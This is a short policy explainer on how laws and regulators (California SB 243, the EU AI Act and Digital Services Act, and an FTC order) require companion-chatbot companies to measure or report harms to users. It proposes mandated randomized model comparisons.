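From July 2027, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, passed in 2025, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm, because it rises both when more users are in danger and when the operator gets better at noticing them. The law also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

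The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health. A suicide attempt after months of conversations with a model might count as a serious incident, but a slight rise in loneliness among 50 million people would not produce a reportable one. The accompanying voluntary code of practice does name harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess.

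Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. This access covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service, or part of it, as one of these. Researchers can ask for data that a company holds, but they can't make the company run an experiment.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots, especially on children and teenagers. Such an order can reveal that a company has measured very little, but it doesn't require the company to measure more.

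None of these rules requires a developer to compare how people fare with different models. A legislature could require any company with more than, say, 10 million users to register one long randomized comparison a year and send the results to a regulator, whether or not they favour the company.
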